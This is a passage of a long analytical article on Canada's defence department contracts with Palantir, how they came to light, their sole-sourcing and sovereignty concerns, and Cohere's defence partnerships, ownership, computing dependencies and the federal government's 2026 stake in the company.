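The $7.4 million purchase may overlap with the earlier ones, but the timing and amounts alone are not enough to tell. The $3.7 million subscription was due to end in June 2026, so the new contract could replace it at about twice the price. It could also replace part of the 2020 contract, on which DND had spent roughly $7.5 million a year. That is somewhat less likely, because the air force uses the software and the 2020 contract was for the special forces.

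The three contracts that DND had signed by June 2025 are worth about $49 million in total. Adding up every figure in the news coverage gives about $118 million, but that sum counts the 2020 contract three times. DND is a modest customer for Palantir. Its six years of spending on the special forces contract come to less than half of what one of Palantir's twenty largest customers pays in an average year.

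### How the contracts became public

According to the government's own record of the 2019 trial, it "was omitted from a previous public disclosure". The 2020 contract did not become public for more than five years, until DND answered a written question from a member of Parliament in September 2025. The question was probably the one about federal use of Palantir that Cheryl Gallant, a Conservative, had filed that May.

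*The Defence Department had a $14M contract with Palantir* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported the answer, which gave the contract's value as almost $14.4 million. That was the original value, but DND had already amended the contract in March 2025, so the true figure was about $30 million higher. According to the article's subheading, the government was no longer using the technology. That was true of Foundry but seems wrong for Gotham, since DND had extended the Gotham contract six months earlier. Readers in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that this was a mid-sized contract that had ended.

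The IJF then obtained records showing the amendments under Canada's access to information law. Officials had marked the contract "not for public disclosure". In 2025, DND spokesperson Andrée-Anne Poulin had blamed the missing entry on an error on the government's contracts website. In 2026, another spokesperson, Kened Sadiku, cited national security and declined to explain why DND had never published the contract. The marking makes an error unlikely, although both spokespeople could be partly right if Poulin did not know about it.

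The $3.7 million subscription became public separately. In April 2026 the government tabled a large set of documents in reply to another Conservative question, this time about contracts with AI companies since January 2023. The Toronto Star found the Palantir order among them, Ballingall reported. Several days later, DND had not answered the Star's questions about the order. With the July purchase, the government again said it had "inadvertently omitted" to announce the contract.

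Special forces have good reasons to hide some of what they buy, because an enemy could learn from the details. That argument is stronger for a contract's technical terms than for its total price, and it hardly applies to software for rescue flights. The secrecy also went well beyond Palantir. The federal government signed $5.4 billion in secret contracts in the 2025/26 fiscal year alone, according to *Feds signed $5.4 billion in secret procurement contracts last year* (Clarke, 2026). The special forces contract is worth less than 1% of that amount, even counting its full value over several years.

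The IJF's findings drew attention partly because of their timing. The Star had revealed the $3.7 million contract a few days earlier, around the time social media users were reviving the claim about Cohere and Palantir. The Star's story may have increased interest in that claim, though there is no direct evidence of this. By 2 June other outlets were repeating the $46.8 million figure. The government launched its AI strategy on 4 June, the day Cohere's denial appeared in BetaKit. The next day the IJF reported that Avi Lewis, leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP), had attacked the contract.

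### Buying without competition

DND bought Gotham without asking other companies to bid. The record of the 2019 trial lists "exclusive rights" as the reason. For the 2020 contract, DND argued that Palantir was the "only supplier that could meet the key requirement". The Deep Dive reported that federal records identify that requirement as the Palantir Intelligence Processing Tool. The argument is nearly circular, because no other company could supply a product defined by Palantir's name. A requirement for software that combines intelligence from several databases would have let DND compare products.

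Sadiku said that few companies in the world had developed such software at the time. That is plausible, but it does not mean Palantir was the only option, and it justifies the original purchase better than an amendment five years later. By 2025 DND might have had a different reason to stay with Palantir, since its analysts knew Gotham and moving their data would have been expensive, but Sadiku did not give this reason in the published remarks.

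The government's representative in the Senate, Pierre Moreau, gave a different account on 9 June. Yonah Martin, a Conservative senator, asked why DND had understated the cost of a Palantir contract by about $30 million. Moreau replied that the contract had followed an "open and competitive bidding process", according to the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026). This contradicts the evidence that the special forces contract was sole-sourced. Moreau may have been thinking of the $3.7 million order, which was placed under supply arrangements that Palantir had to compete to join, though joining them does not mean that it competed for each order.

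Members of Parliament were already arguing about this kind of buying. On 3 June James Bezan, a Conservative, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence that a bill creating a new defence purchasing agency would let ministers hide behind national security when they excluded companies from competing. Stephen Fuhr, the secretary of state for defence procurement, answered that the national security exemption already existed and that governments of both parties had always been able to sole-source (*Evidence*, 2026). He added that Parliament and the Auditor General would still hold the agency to account. The special forces contract raises doubts about that argument, because the answer Parliament received in 2025 left out two-thirds of its value.

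A few months before the 2020 defence contract, Palantir made David MacNaughton, a former Canadian ambassador to Washington, president of its Canadian subsidiary. In September 2020, the federal ethics commissioner found that MacNaughton had broken conflict-of-interest rules by meeting senior officials to offer Palantir's help with COVID-19. Hemmadi reports no evidence that he influenced the defence contract.

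### Dependence on a US company

Critics also worried that the US government could get Canadian military data through Palantir. Jennifer Evans, of the research firm PatternPulse AI, pointed to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that can compel companies to hand over data. DND has a fairly strong answer for Gotham. Poulin said that Palantir had no access to the information and that DND used the software only on closed, classified networks inside secure facilities, which would make it hard for Palantir to hand over the data. But DND made that statement about Gotham in 2025, and it does not show where the data in the later subscription is stored.

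A closed network does less to protect DND from losing its supplier. Gotham could keep running for a while without Palantir, but DND would still need the company for updates, repairs and licences. The amendments paid for support services and staff travel, so the special forces rely on Palantir's staff as well as its software. The Fable cut-off showed that the US government was willing to interrupt allies' access to American AI.

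NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, is a different example of dependence. Air force records show that a US contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, was working with Palantir to connect NORAD radar to the Maven Smart System across Canada's air defence regions. DND refused to tell Parliament how NORAD uses Palantir, saying the information was "proprietary to the United States Government".

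Defence Minister David McGuinty called the $3.7 million contract a "legitimate procurement" when reporters asked about it at a defence trade show near Ottawa. He stressed that the seller was Palantir Canada, "a Canadian company, subsidiary to Palantir global", and promised to look at data sovereignty. The subsidiary's location matters for jobs and taxes, but its US parent still makes the software and controls the business. Calling the subsidiary Canadian could also matter for the government's goal of having Canadian firms win 70% of defence acquisitions within a decade, which would be easier to reach if purchases from such subsidiaries counted.

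NDP leader Lewis argued that the special forces contract could threaten Prime Minister Mark Carney's plans for data sovereignty. *NDP's Lewis slams secret federal contract with Palantir* (Vescera, 2026) reports that Palantir called the comments "inaccurate and baseless". In a statement on 12 May, Lewis had argued more broadly that there was "no real data sovereignty" in AI while US technology giants dominated it (NDP, 2026). DND's closed networks support Palantir's position if sovereignty means keeping foreigners away from the data, but Lewis has the better case if it means being able to do without a foreign supplier.

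Palantir is only a small part of DND's reliance on US technology. *National Defence Has Doubled New Contracts With U.S. Tech Giants* (Cosh, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the department had signed new contracts worth $67.7 million with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and their Canadian subsidiaries. That is more than the total for all the Palantir contracts known before July.

DND defends Gotham partly by arguing that Canada's allies and NATO use Palantir, which makes it easier to work together. Some of those allies are moving away from the company. French intelligence has dropped Palantir, and Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026), in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, found defence ministries looking for ways to rely on it less. Others still use it. Poland has signed a US$300 million contract that brings Palantir into every branch of its military,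 according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. In Britain, Find Tender's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* records a direct award by the defence ministry, and the House of Lords' *Palantir* includes a complaint that the company won £240 million of work without a tender. In the United States, Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, described a memo that ordered agencies to find uses for Palantir's software without giving the required justification for skipping competition. DND's argument will probably hold as long as the US military uses Palantir, whatever the Europeans do, because Canada works most closely with American forces.

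### Immigration enforcement and war

Some of Palantir's critics object to the company itself, whatever DND does with its software. Their main complaint is its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which has carried out the Trump administration's crackdown on immigrants. Since January 2025, Palantir has signed more than US$81 million in contracts with ICE. One, worth US$30 million, pays for ImmigrationOS, a system that combines federal databases to track undocumented immigrants. Fortune (2025) wrote that the backlash grew that year as videos of ICE's aggressive arrests spread on social media. Organisations including Amnesty International and the American Immigration Council have criticised the company.

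In an account published by 404 Media, Palantir wrote that ICE investigators approached it again in late 2024 because their custom-built software was not producing results. By March 2025 they wanted help across the whole agency, and Palantir expanded its contract after a three-week trial. The account explains how Palantir got the work, but its critics object to what ICE does with the results. Palantir also says its technology preserves privacy and civil liberties.

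Palantir's military work and its chief executive's remarks added to the hostility. The US Army gave Palantir a framework contract worth up to US$10 billion in August 2025. Alex Karp, the chief executive, has said that its technology helps institutions to "scare our enemies and, on occasion, kill them", as The Peak noted. He also told investors that Palantir wanted US companies and the US government to have "an unfair advantage", a remark that was more awkward for a Canadian buyer.

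Canada's purchasing rules had already proved poorly suited to handling objections to a supplier's other work. When Palantir applied to bid on federal AI projects, applicants had to describe how they dealt with ethical questions. The Logic found that Palantir's 52-page submission apparently left out its contracts with US law enforcement, and that officials could not take those contracts into account. Daniel Munro of the University of Toronto called the omission "a huge elephant in the room". Fair competition, closed data networks and published prices do not stop a government from buying from a company whose other work many of its citizens oppose.

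That objection would also have been the easiest to apply to Cohere, because a Palantir partner could attract criticism for helping Palantir's business even if it handled no Canadian military data and did no work for ICE.

### The promise to buy Canadian AI

The government's new strategy, "AI for All", made the Palantir contracts harder to defend because it described Ottawa as the "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian AI, a large, dependable buyer whose orders help young companies grow. The strategy aims to raise the share of Canadian businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034. It sets aside $500 million for stakes in promising companies and $700 million for computing power.

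Al Vigier, who runs the Vancouver AI company Caseway, argued in *Canada's AI strategy shouldn't include secret Palantir bills* (Vigier, 2026) that the government was already a serious customer for AI but bought it from Americans, and in secret. Vigier complained that the strategy did not oblige departments to buy from Canadian firms or to do so openly. Its funding went to shares, computers and certification, none of which, Vigier pointed out, was a purchase order. Vigier wanted every department to spend a fixed percentage of its AI budget on Canadian-controlled products and to publish the results each quarter.

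Caseway sells decision-support software of the kind Vigier wants the government to buy, and Vigier asked readers to take this into account. Some of the proposals would suit such a company, including easier access to government supplier lists for firms with fewer than 50 people, and starting with the courts, public safety and defence instead of health. This interest does not make the criticism wrong, since the sums and the secrecy are on record and DND's purchases fit poorly with a promise to buy Canadian.

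They do not break that promise, however. DND signed the special forces contract six years before the strategy existed, and the strategy did not commit the government to cancelling old contracts. Gotham would also be difficult to replace quickly. DND could add a Cohere model to its systems, but it would still need software to do Gotham's job.

Lewis's objections went further than Vigier's. In an NDP (2026) statement on the day of the launch, Lewis called the strategy "heavy on hype" and warned that it ignored what AI would do to workers, especially young ones. Buying from Cohere instead of Palantir would resolve Vigier's complaint but leave much of Lewis's unaddressed.

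None of DND's contracts is evidence of a tie between Palantir and Cohere. The special forces began using Gotham years before Cohere's 2024 pilot, and the contract records do not mention a Cohere model. DND's evaluation of Foundry ran into March 2024, but that timing is not enough to identify DND as the unnamed prospective customer in the pilot, because Palantir has hundreds of customers and many of them were testing language models that year.

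## Which foreign and military partners does Cohere accept?

Cohere's denial applied only to Palantir, not to defence work in general. By mid-2026, Cohere had agreements or plans with five defence companies, all foreign or foreign-owned. It did not avoid the American military either, having announced an agreement in 2025 with Second Front, a US supplier to the Pentagon.

### Defence agreements

Most of the known deals are at an early stage or depend on the other company winning a Canadian contract.

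| Partner | What the AI is for | How firm the arrangement is |
|---|---|---|
| Saab (Sweden) | Mission support, maintenance and information processing for a surveillance jet | Exploratory, and tied to Saab's attempt to sell the jet to Canada |
| ThyssenKrupp Marine Systems, or TKMS (Germany) | Canada's next submarines | Tied to TKMS's bid |
| Hanwha Ocean (South Korea) | Canada's next submarines | Tied to Hanwha's bid |
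| Thales Canada (French-owned) | Naval and maritime operations | Announced as a partnership; unclear whether it is binding |
| Indra (Spain) | AI for businesses, and tools for multinational military operations | A plan to work together; unclear whether it is binding |
| Royal Canadian Navy | Keeping patrol, support and auxiliary ships ready for service | Two reported contracts, which may really be Thales's |

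The Saab agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what two parties intend to do, usually without obliging either to buy or build anything. According to BetaKit's *Cohere teams up with Swedish defence firm Saab on AI*, the companies will explore putting Cohere's AI into the GlobalEye, a Bombardier business jet that Saab equips to detect and identify objects in the air, at sea and on land. They have chosen some pilot projects, but Saab did not describe them.

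Those pilots could end without a sale, as the one involving Palantir did. But Saab and Cohere agreed to explore a joint product and announced it, while Cohere says a prospective customer requested the 2024 pilot. Even so, an agreement to explore a product falls slightly short of a partnership in the narrow sense.

Saab told BetaKit that the agreement was "directly connected" to its hopes of selling the GlobalEye to Canada. Saab was also offering its Gripen fighter while Ottawa reviewed a planned purchase of 88 American F-35s. A foreign bidder that brings in a Canadian AI company can promise the government more Canadian work, so deals like this may have as much to do with winning the sale as with any military need for a language model.

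Cohere applied the same logic to its submarine agreements. It teamed up with both TKMS and Hanwha, the two shortlisted bidders to supply the navy's next submarine fleet, so it could have a role whichever won. The government had indicated that it would choose only one. BetaKit does not explain what the AI would do or whether either agreement is binding. TKMS already uses Cohere's products, according to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026), but it could be using them for office work.

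The navy contracts are the most doubtful item. In *Cohere Joins Forces with Thales Canada to Advance Defence-Focused AI*, an article for the law firm Goodmans, Hu writes that Cohere "already has two contracts" with the Royal Canadian Navy. The work is supposed to cover the readiness of Arctic and offshore patrol ships, joint support ships, minor warships and auxiliary vessels. That sounds like maintenance work, which suits Thales much better than a company that makes language models, so Hu probably credited Cohere with Thales's contracts. If so, Cohere's AI may still reach the navy through Thales, but Cohere would not be the navy's supplier.

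Cohere announced its plans with Indra on 20 May 2026, two weeks before it confirmed the Palantir denial. In *Cohere eyes Spanish team-ups as Ottawa and Madrid vow AI collaboration*, Hemmadi (2026) describes Cohere's agreement with the Spanish startup Multiverse Computing, from the same day, as non-binding, but does not say whether the Indra agreement is too. Tools for multinational operations would probably have to exchange information with allied systems, and some allies use Palantir. Cohere's models could therefore work alongside Palantir's software without any agreement between the two companies.

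### Cohere's limits on customers

The standard Frosst gave in 2025 was that clients follow Cohere's terms of use. That standard concerns what a client does with a model, so it would not by itself exclude an arms maker, a foreign army or Palantir.

Private deployment makes the standard hard to enforce, because Cohere can't monitor an installed model or switch it off. If a police force broke the terms, Cohere would have to hear about it from someone else. It could then sue, stop providing updates and support, or refuse to renew the licence, but the installed model would keep working in the meantime.

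Cohere therefore has the most influence before it signs a contract, when it can still turn a customer away. How it chooses customers matters more than it would for a company that can monitor its service. BetaKit asked about how Cohere chooses customers but did not publish an answer.

### What Cohere means by sovereignty

Cohere's founders do not think a sovereign country has to make everything itself. In BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026), Frosst compares AI with electricity. Ontario gets roughly 55% of its power from nuclear plants, and it has to work with other people to keep them running. Frosst still calls this a sovereign capability, because decisions made in Ontario keep the lights on. He repeats a line from Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that "Sovereignty doesn't mean isolation", and says that by sovereignty he means "autonomy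 and agency".

The comparison works well for a model that a customer has already installed, because the model, like a power station with fuel in stock, keeps running when a foreign supplier withdraws. The comparison works less well for developing new models, which takes large numbers of advanced chips. A country that lost its chip supply could keep running its existing language models, but they can fall behind other countries' models within months, whereas power stations last for decades.

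In *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026), Gomez argues more broadly that countries should stop renting AI from foreign providers who can withdraw it, and that each needs a domestic "infrastructure champion" to run its data centres. But he accepts that most countries cannot afford every part of an AI system, from power and chips to models. He told Nolan that "we have to back champions and not spread our bets", and he wants democracies to fund a few champions and share capacity through trusted partners.

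Cost is the best argument for this approach, since ten small national projects might produce ten weak models. But Gomez also warns against a "single point of failure", and concentrating money in a few companies makes each one's failure more serious. Private deployment partly answers this objection because customers could keep using their copies of a model if Cohere collapsed, though they would still need someone to build the next one. Gomez also has an interest in the approach, as he runs one of the likely champions.

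Nolan points out that "sovereign AI" has no settled definition. Some people use it to mean control over data, others the ability to build advanced models, and others keeping sensitive information inside a country's borders. Companies and governments can therefore claim progress while avoiding the definitions that are harder to meet. Michel Richer, who runs the AI business of Bell, a Cohere partner and customer, gave BetaKit one of these harder definitions: nobody from an outside jurisdiction should have access to the data or be able to "decide what runs and what doesn't". Whether Cohere meets that standard depends on who owns the company, who controls the computers and who can cut off the service.

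### Who owns Cohere

Cohere is a Canadian company with many foreign investors. It has more than 60 investors in total, according to CB Insights, a research firm cited by Trinh. In October 2026, Cohere (2026) announced the initial close of a funding round with a target of $7 billion. The companies of Schwarz Group, a German retailer, lead the round. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that they had earlier committed US$600 million. The other investors include the US chip company Nvidia, Saudi Aramco's venture fund Prosperity7, Bell's investment arm and the Canadian government.

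Having many foreign investors does not mean that any of them controls Cohere. Dina gives a valuation of $35.7 billion, which appears to include the full $7 billion round. If so, the investors in this round would together own about 20% of the company. Voting rights and board seats could give some of them more influence than their shares suggest.

The merger with the German company Aleph Alpha would change Cohere's ownership only slightly. Cohere's shareholders would get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to Stan, who calls the deal an acquisition presented as a merger. Cohere's annual recurring revenue reached US$240 million this year, while Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue was less than €1 million, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Gomez would remain chief executive, and Aleph Alpha's co-chief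 executive, Ilhan Scheer, would become chief operating officer.

The companies signed the merger agreement on 16 September, but regulators still had to approve it. The merger had not closed by 5 October, and on 29 October McLauchlan (2026) wrote in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* that Cohere was in the "final steps" of the acquisition.

Germany may gain more influence than the 10% suggests. In November the federal government said it planned to take a symbolic one-euro stake in Cohere and was considering a larger one, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (2026). The stake comes with special rights, according to the same news agency's *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*. One euro buys a negligible share of a company this size, so the government presumably wants the stake for these rights. In its merger announcement, Cohere (2026) had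 promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", and the German stake may be one of them.

Canadian ownership could itself be a problem in Europe. A draft European Union law sets out four levels of sovereignty for sensitive public work, and the highest requires EU ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals, and independence from the laws of other countries. Cohere would probably miss that level even with a headquarters in Berlin, because its existing shareholders would hold 90% of the merged company. Stan notes that Dutch officials blocked a US company's €100 million purchase of the cloud provider Solvinity in May because the buyer was American-owned. A German ministry could reasonably have the same concerns about a Canadian supplier that Canadians have about Palantir.

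### Who controls the computers, and who can cut them off

A customer that runs Cohere's models privately on its own servers controls the computers. The Command A models run on two graphics processors, which makes this practical for organisations without a large data centre. A customer that uses Cohere through Microsoft's or Oracle's cloud has less control, because a US company runs the machines and could suspend the service.

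Cohere relies on other companies for the advanced chips it needs to develop new models. Gomez has said that Cohere builds its technology from scratch and has "no external dependencies other than chips", but that exception is large. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most large models run on, is American and subject to US export rules. Washington could use those rules to make it harder for Cohere to get chips for its next model, or for a Canadian bank to replace the chips it runs a model on, but it could not use them to switch off a model on chips the bank already owns.

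Cohere also depends on others for data centres. CoreWeave, a US company, was to build its multibillion-dollar data centre in Canada, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Nvidia-backed AI firm teams up with CoreWeave for Canada's new data centre*. In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) finalised up to $240 million, about a third of the total, for Cohere's $725 million computing project, and said the new data centre would open that year. The project was meant to build domestic capacity, but the builder was American. The location still helps, because Canadian law applies to the building and the machines inside it. But a data centre in Canada does not meet Richer's standard if a foreign operator can decide what runs there.

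中财网 reports that Schwarz is to supply computing power in Europe through its cloud business, StackIT. That would reduce Cohere's reliance on American clouds, though Schwarz would be both an investor in Cohere and its supplier.

HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, plans to develop Arabic and specialised models with Cohere. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models* reports that HUMAIN will set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for Cohere's next generation of models, which should be running by the last quarter of 2027. This would be Cohere's first computing expansion outside North America. The companies announced the agreement during a visit by Carney to Saudi Arabia. The article does not say whether the agreement is binding.

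If HUMAIN withdrew, customers' installed models would keep working, but Cohere could lose computing power it had counted on for research and training. The damage would depend on how much of its capacity was in Saudi Arabia by then. The agreement would give a foreign state-owned company some influence over the pace of Cohere's development, the kind of dependence Gomez warns other countries about. Cohere could reduce the risk by keeping enough capacity elsewhere to continue without HUMAIN.

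The table applies the three questions to these ties and to a hypothetical agreement with Palantir.

| Tie | Effect on who owns Cohere | Who would control the computers | What the other side could cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha merger | About 10% for Aleph Alpha's shareholders; special rights for Germany through its separate stake | Cohere, Schwarz or the customer, depending on the service | Depends on Germany's rights |
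| US chips | Nvidia is also an investor | Whoever buys the chips | New chips, but not ones already in use |
| CoreWeave data centre | None from the building contract | CoreWeave, if it also operates the site | Computing power for developing models |
| HUMAIN agreement | None from the agreement itself | HUMAIN | Computing power for developing models |
| Cohere model sold through Palantir (hypothetical) | None, unless Palantir also invested | Palantir or the customer, depending on where the software runs | A hosted service; on the customer's own network, mainly updates and support |

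### Would Palantir be different?

The best reason to treat Palantir differently is its place in the customer's systems. Its software connects a government department's data, the model and the actions that employees take, whereas a chip maker doesn't organise the department's files or decide how staff use them. A department might buy a Cohere model to avoid relying on the United States, then find it could use the model only through an American platform. It could replace the model fairly easily, but replacing the platform would mean moving its data and retraining its staff.

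Cohere also needs advanced chips and has few alternatives to American ones, but it does not need Palantir. It can already sell directly to customers, through cloud companies or with consultants such as PwC. Because a partnership with Palantir would be optional, and many Canadians associate the company with US immigration enforcement, it would be harder to justify than Cohere's reliance on Nvidia.

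Cohere's own account of sovereignty, however, allows foreign partners as long as the customer keeps control. A Canadian bank that ran Cohere's and Palantir's software on its own isolated network would have more control than one that used Cohere through Microsoft's cloud. If selling through Microsoft and Oracle is compatible with sovereignty, the nationality of Palantir's owners can't be enough reason to refuse it.

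Cohere also sells to American customers. Gomez has said, as BetaKit reports, that about 80% of the company's revenue in 2025 came from the United States and that this share fell to less than half by early 2026. Total revenue more than doubled over the same period, so American sales may have grown even as their share fell.

Anyone who opposed a Palantir partnership on moral grounds because of Palantir's work for ICE would also have to explain why Cohere's partnership with a company owned by the Saudi state was acceptable. One possible answer is that making Arabic models is different from helping an agency find people to deport. But that answer depends on what the AI is for, and a Palantir project could also have a harmless purpose, such as scheduling repairs at a water utility.

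The case against Palantir is strongest when Palantir hosts and controls a joint service, and much weaker when a customer connects the two products on its own network. Cohere has not publicly drawn this distinction or criticised Palantir's other work. Its public account of sovereignty therefore does not rule out a future partnership, although a deal would probably make it harder for Cohere to market itself as an alternative to American suppliers.

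### Ottawa's stake

The federal stake that Carney announced on 29 October 2026 is worth up to $1.6 billion Canadian (about US$1.14 billion). The government calls it a commercial investment alongside private investors, and will pay in stages while Cohere reports on its progress. At the $35.7 billion valuation, the full amount would buy about 4.5% of the company, or slightly less if the Aleph Alpha merger creates more shares.

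The Prime Minister of Canada lists five commitments from Cohere:

- add 1,000 or more technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- put $1.7 billion or more into new Canadian computing capacity by the same year;
- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters;
- support research partnerships in Canada and offer openings to students and new graduates;
- continue its work on AI safety with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

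Cohere's promise to stay Canadian allows its second headquarters in Berlin and doesn't require Canadians to own most of the company. Incorporation in Canada is a weak test on its own, since Palantir's Canadian subsidiary also counts as a Canadian company. Cohere has a much better claim because its founders run it from Toronto and it has no foreign parent. But a later sale of shares could change who controls it without breaking the promise as announced.

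The government argues that the public money will give Canadians more choice over which AI they use, more control over their sensitive information, and a share of any profits. Cohere's annual recurring revenue rose by more than 165% in the year to September, and it now has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier, Dina reports. Without public money, Cohere might have had to rely more on foreign investors, whose interests could eventually lead it to leave Canada.

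The private investors offer some reassurance about the price, but several have other reasons to support Cohere. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, Bell is a customer and partner, and Schwarz plans to supply cloud computing. Cohere has promised to spend $1.7 billion on computing, which is more than the federal investment, and some of that will probably go to American chip makers. The spending could give Canada more computing power, but it would not end the country's reliance on US technology.

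Critics object to the size of the investment and to the government favouring one company at all. Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, writes that it is probably the largest federal equity investment in a single private technology company, and three times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, a federal fund with a similar purpose. Solomon has said it won't be the last investment of this kind. If Cohere fails, the government could lose both its money and the company at the centre of its plans for sovereign AI.

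Others doubt that the models are good enough. The opmwire newsletter article *cohere the lululemon of frontier llms* argues that Cohere has gone a long time without a model that competes on the balance between ability and cost. The article is a polemic, but the criticism matters because a government that chose a much weaker domestic model for the sake of sovereignty would get worse results. Cohere answers that its customers want help with expenses and contracts, not abstract mathematics. That is reasonable for office work, but less so for the most demanding defence and security tasks.

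The five commitments do not limit which companies Cohere can work with or require it to disclose its customers or partners. The promised progress reports cover the commitments, such as jobs and investment, so they would not necessarily reveal a new pilot or resale agreement. The investment contract could contain stricter terms. Several days after the announcement, venture capitalists were still asking what milestones Cohere had to meet and what control the government would have, according to Scott.

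A partnership with Palantir would not breach any of the announced commitments. The government could object as a shareholder, but a stake of about 4.5% would not give it enough votes to block the deal. Objecting on principle would also be awkward, because its own defence department buys Palantir's software.
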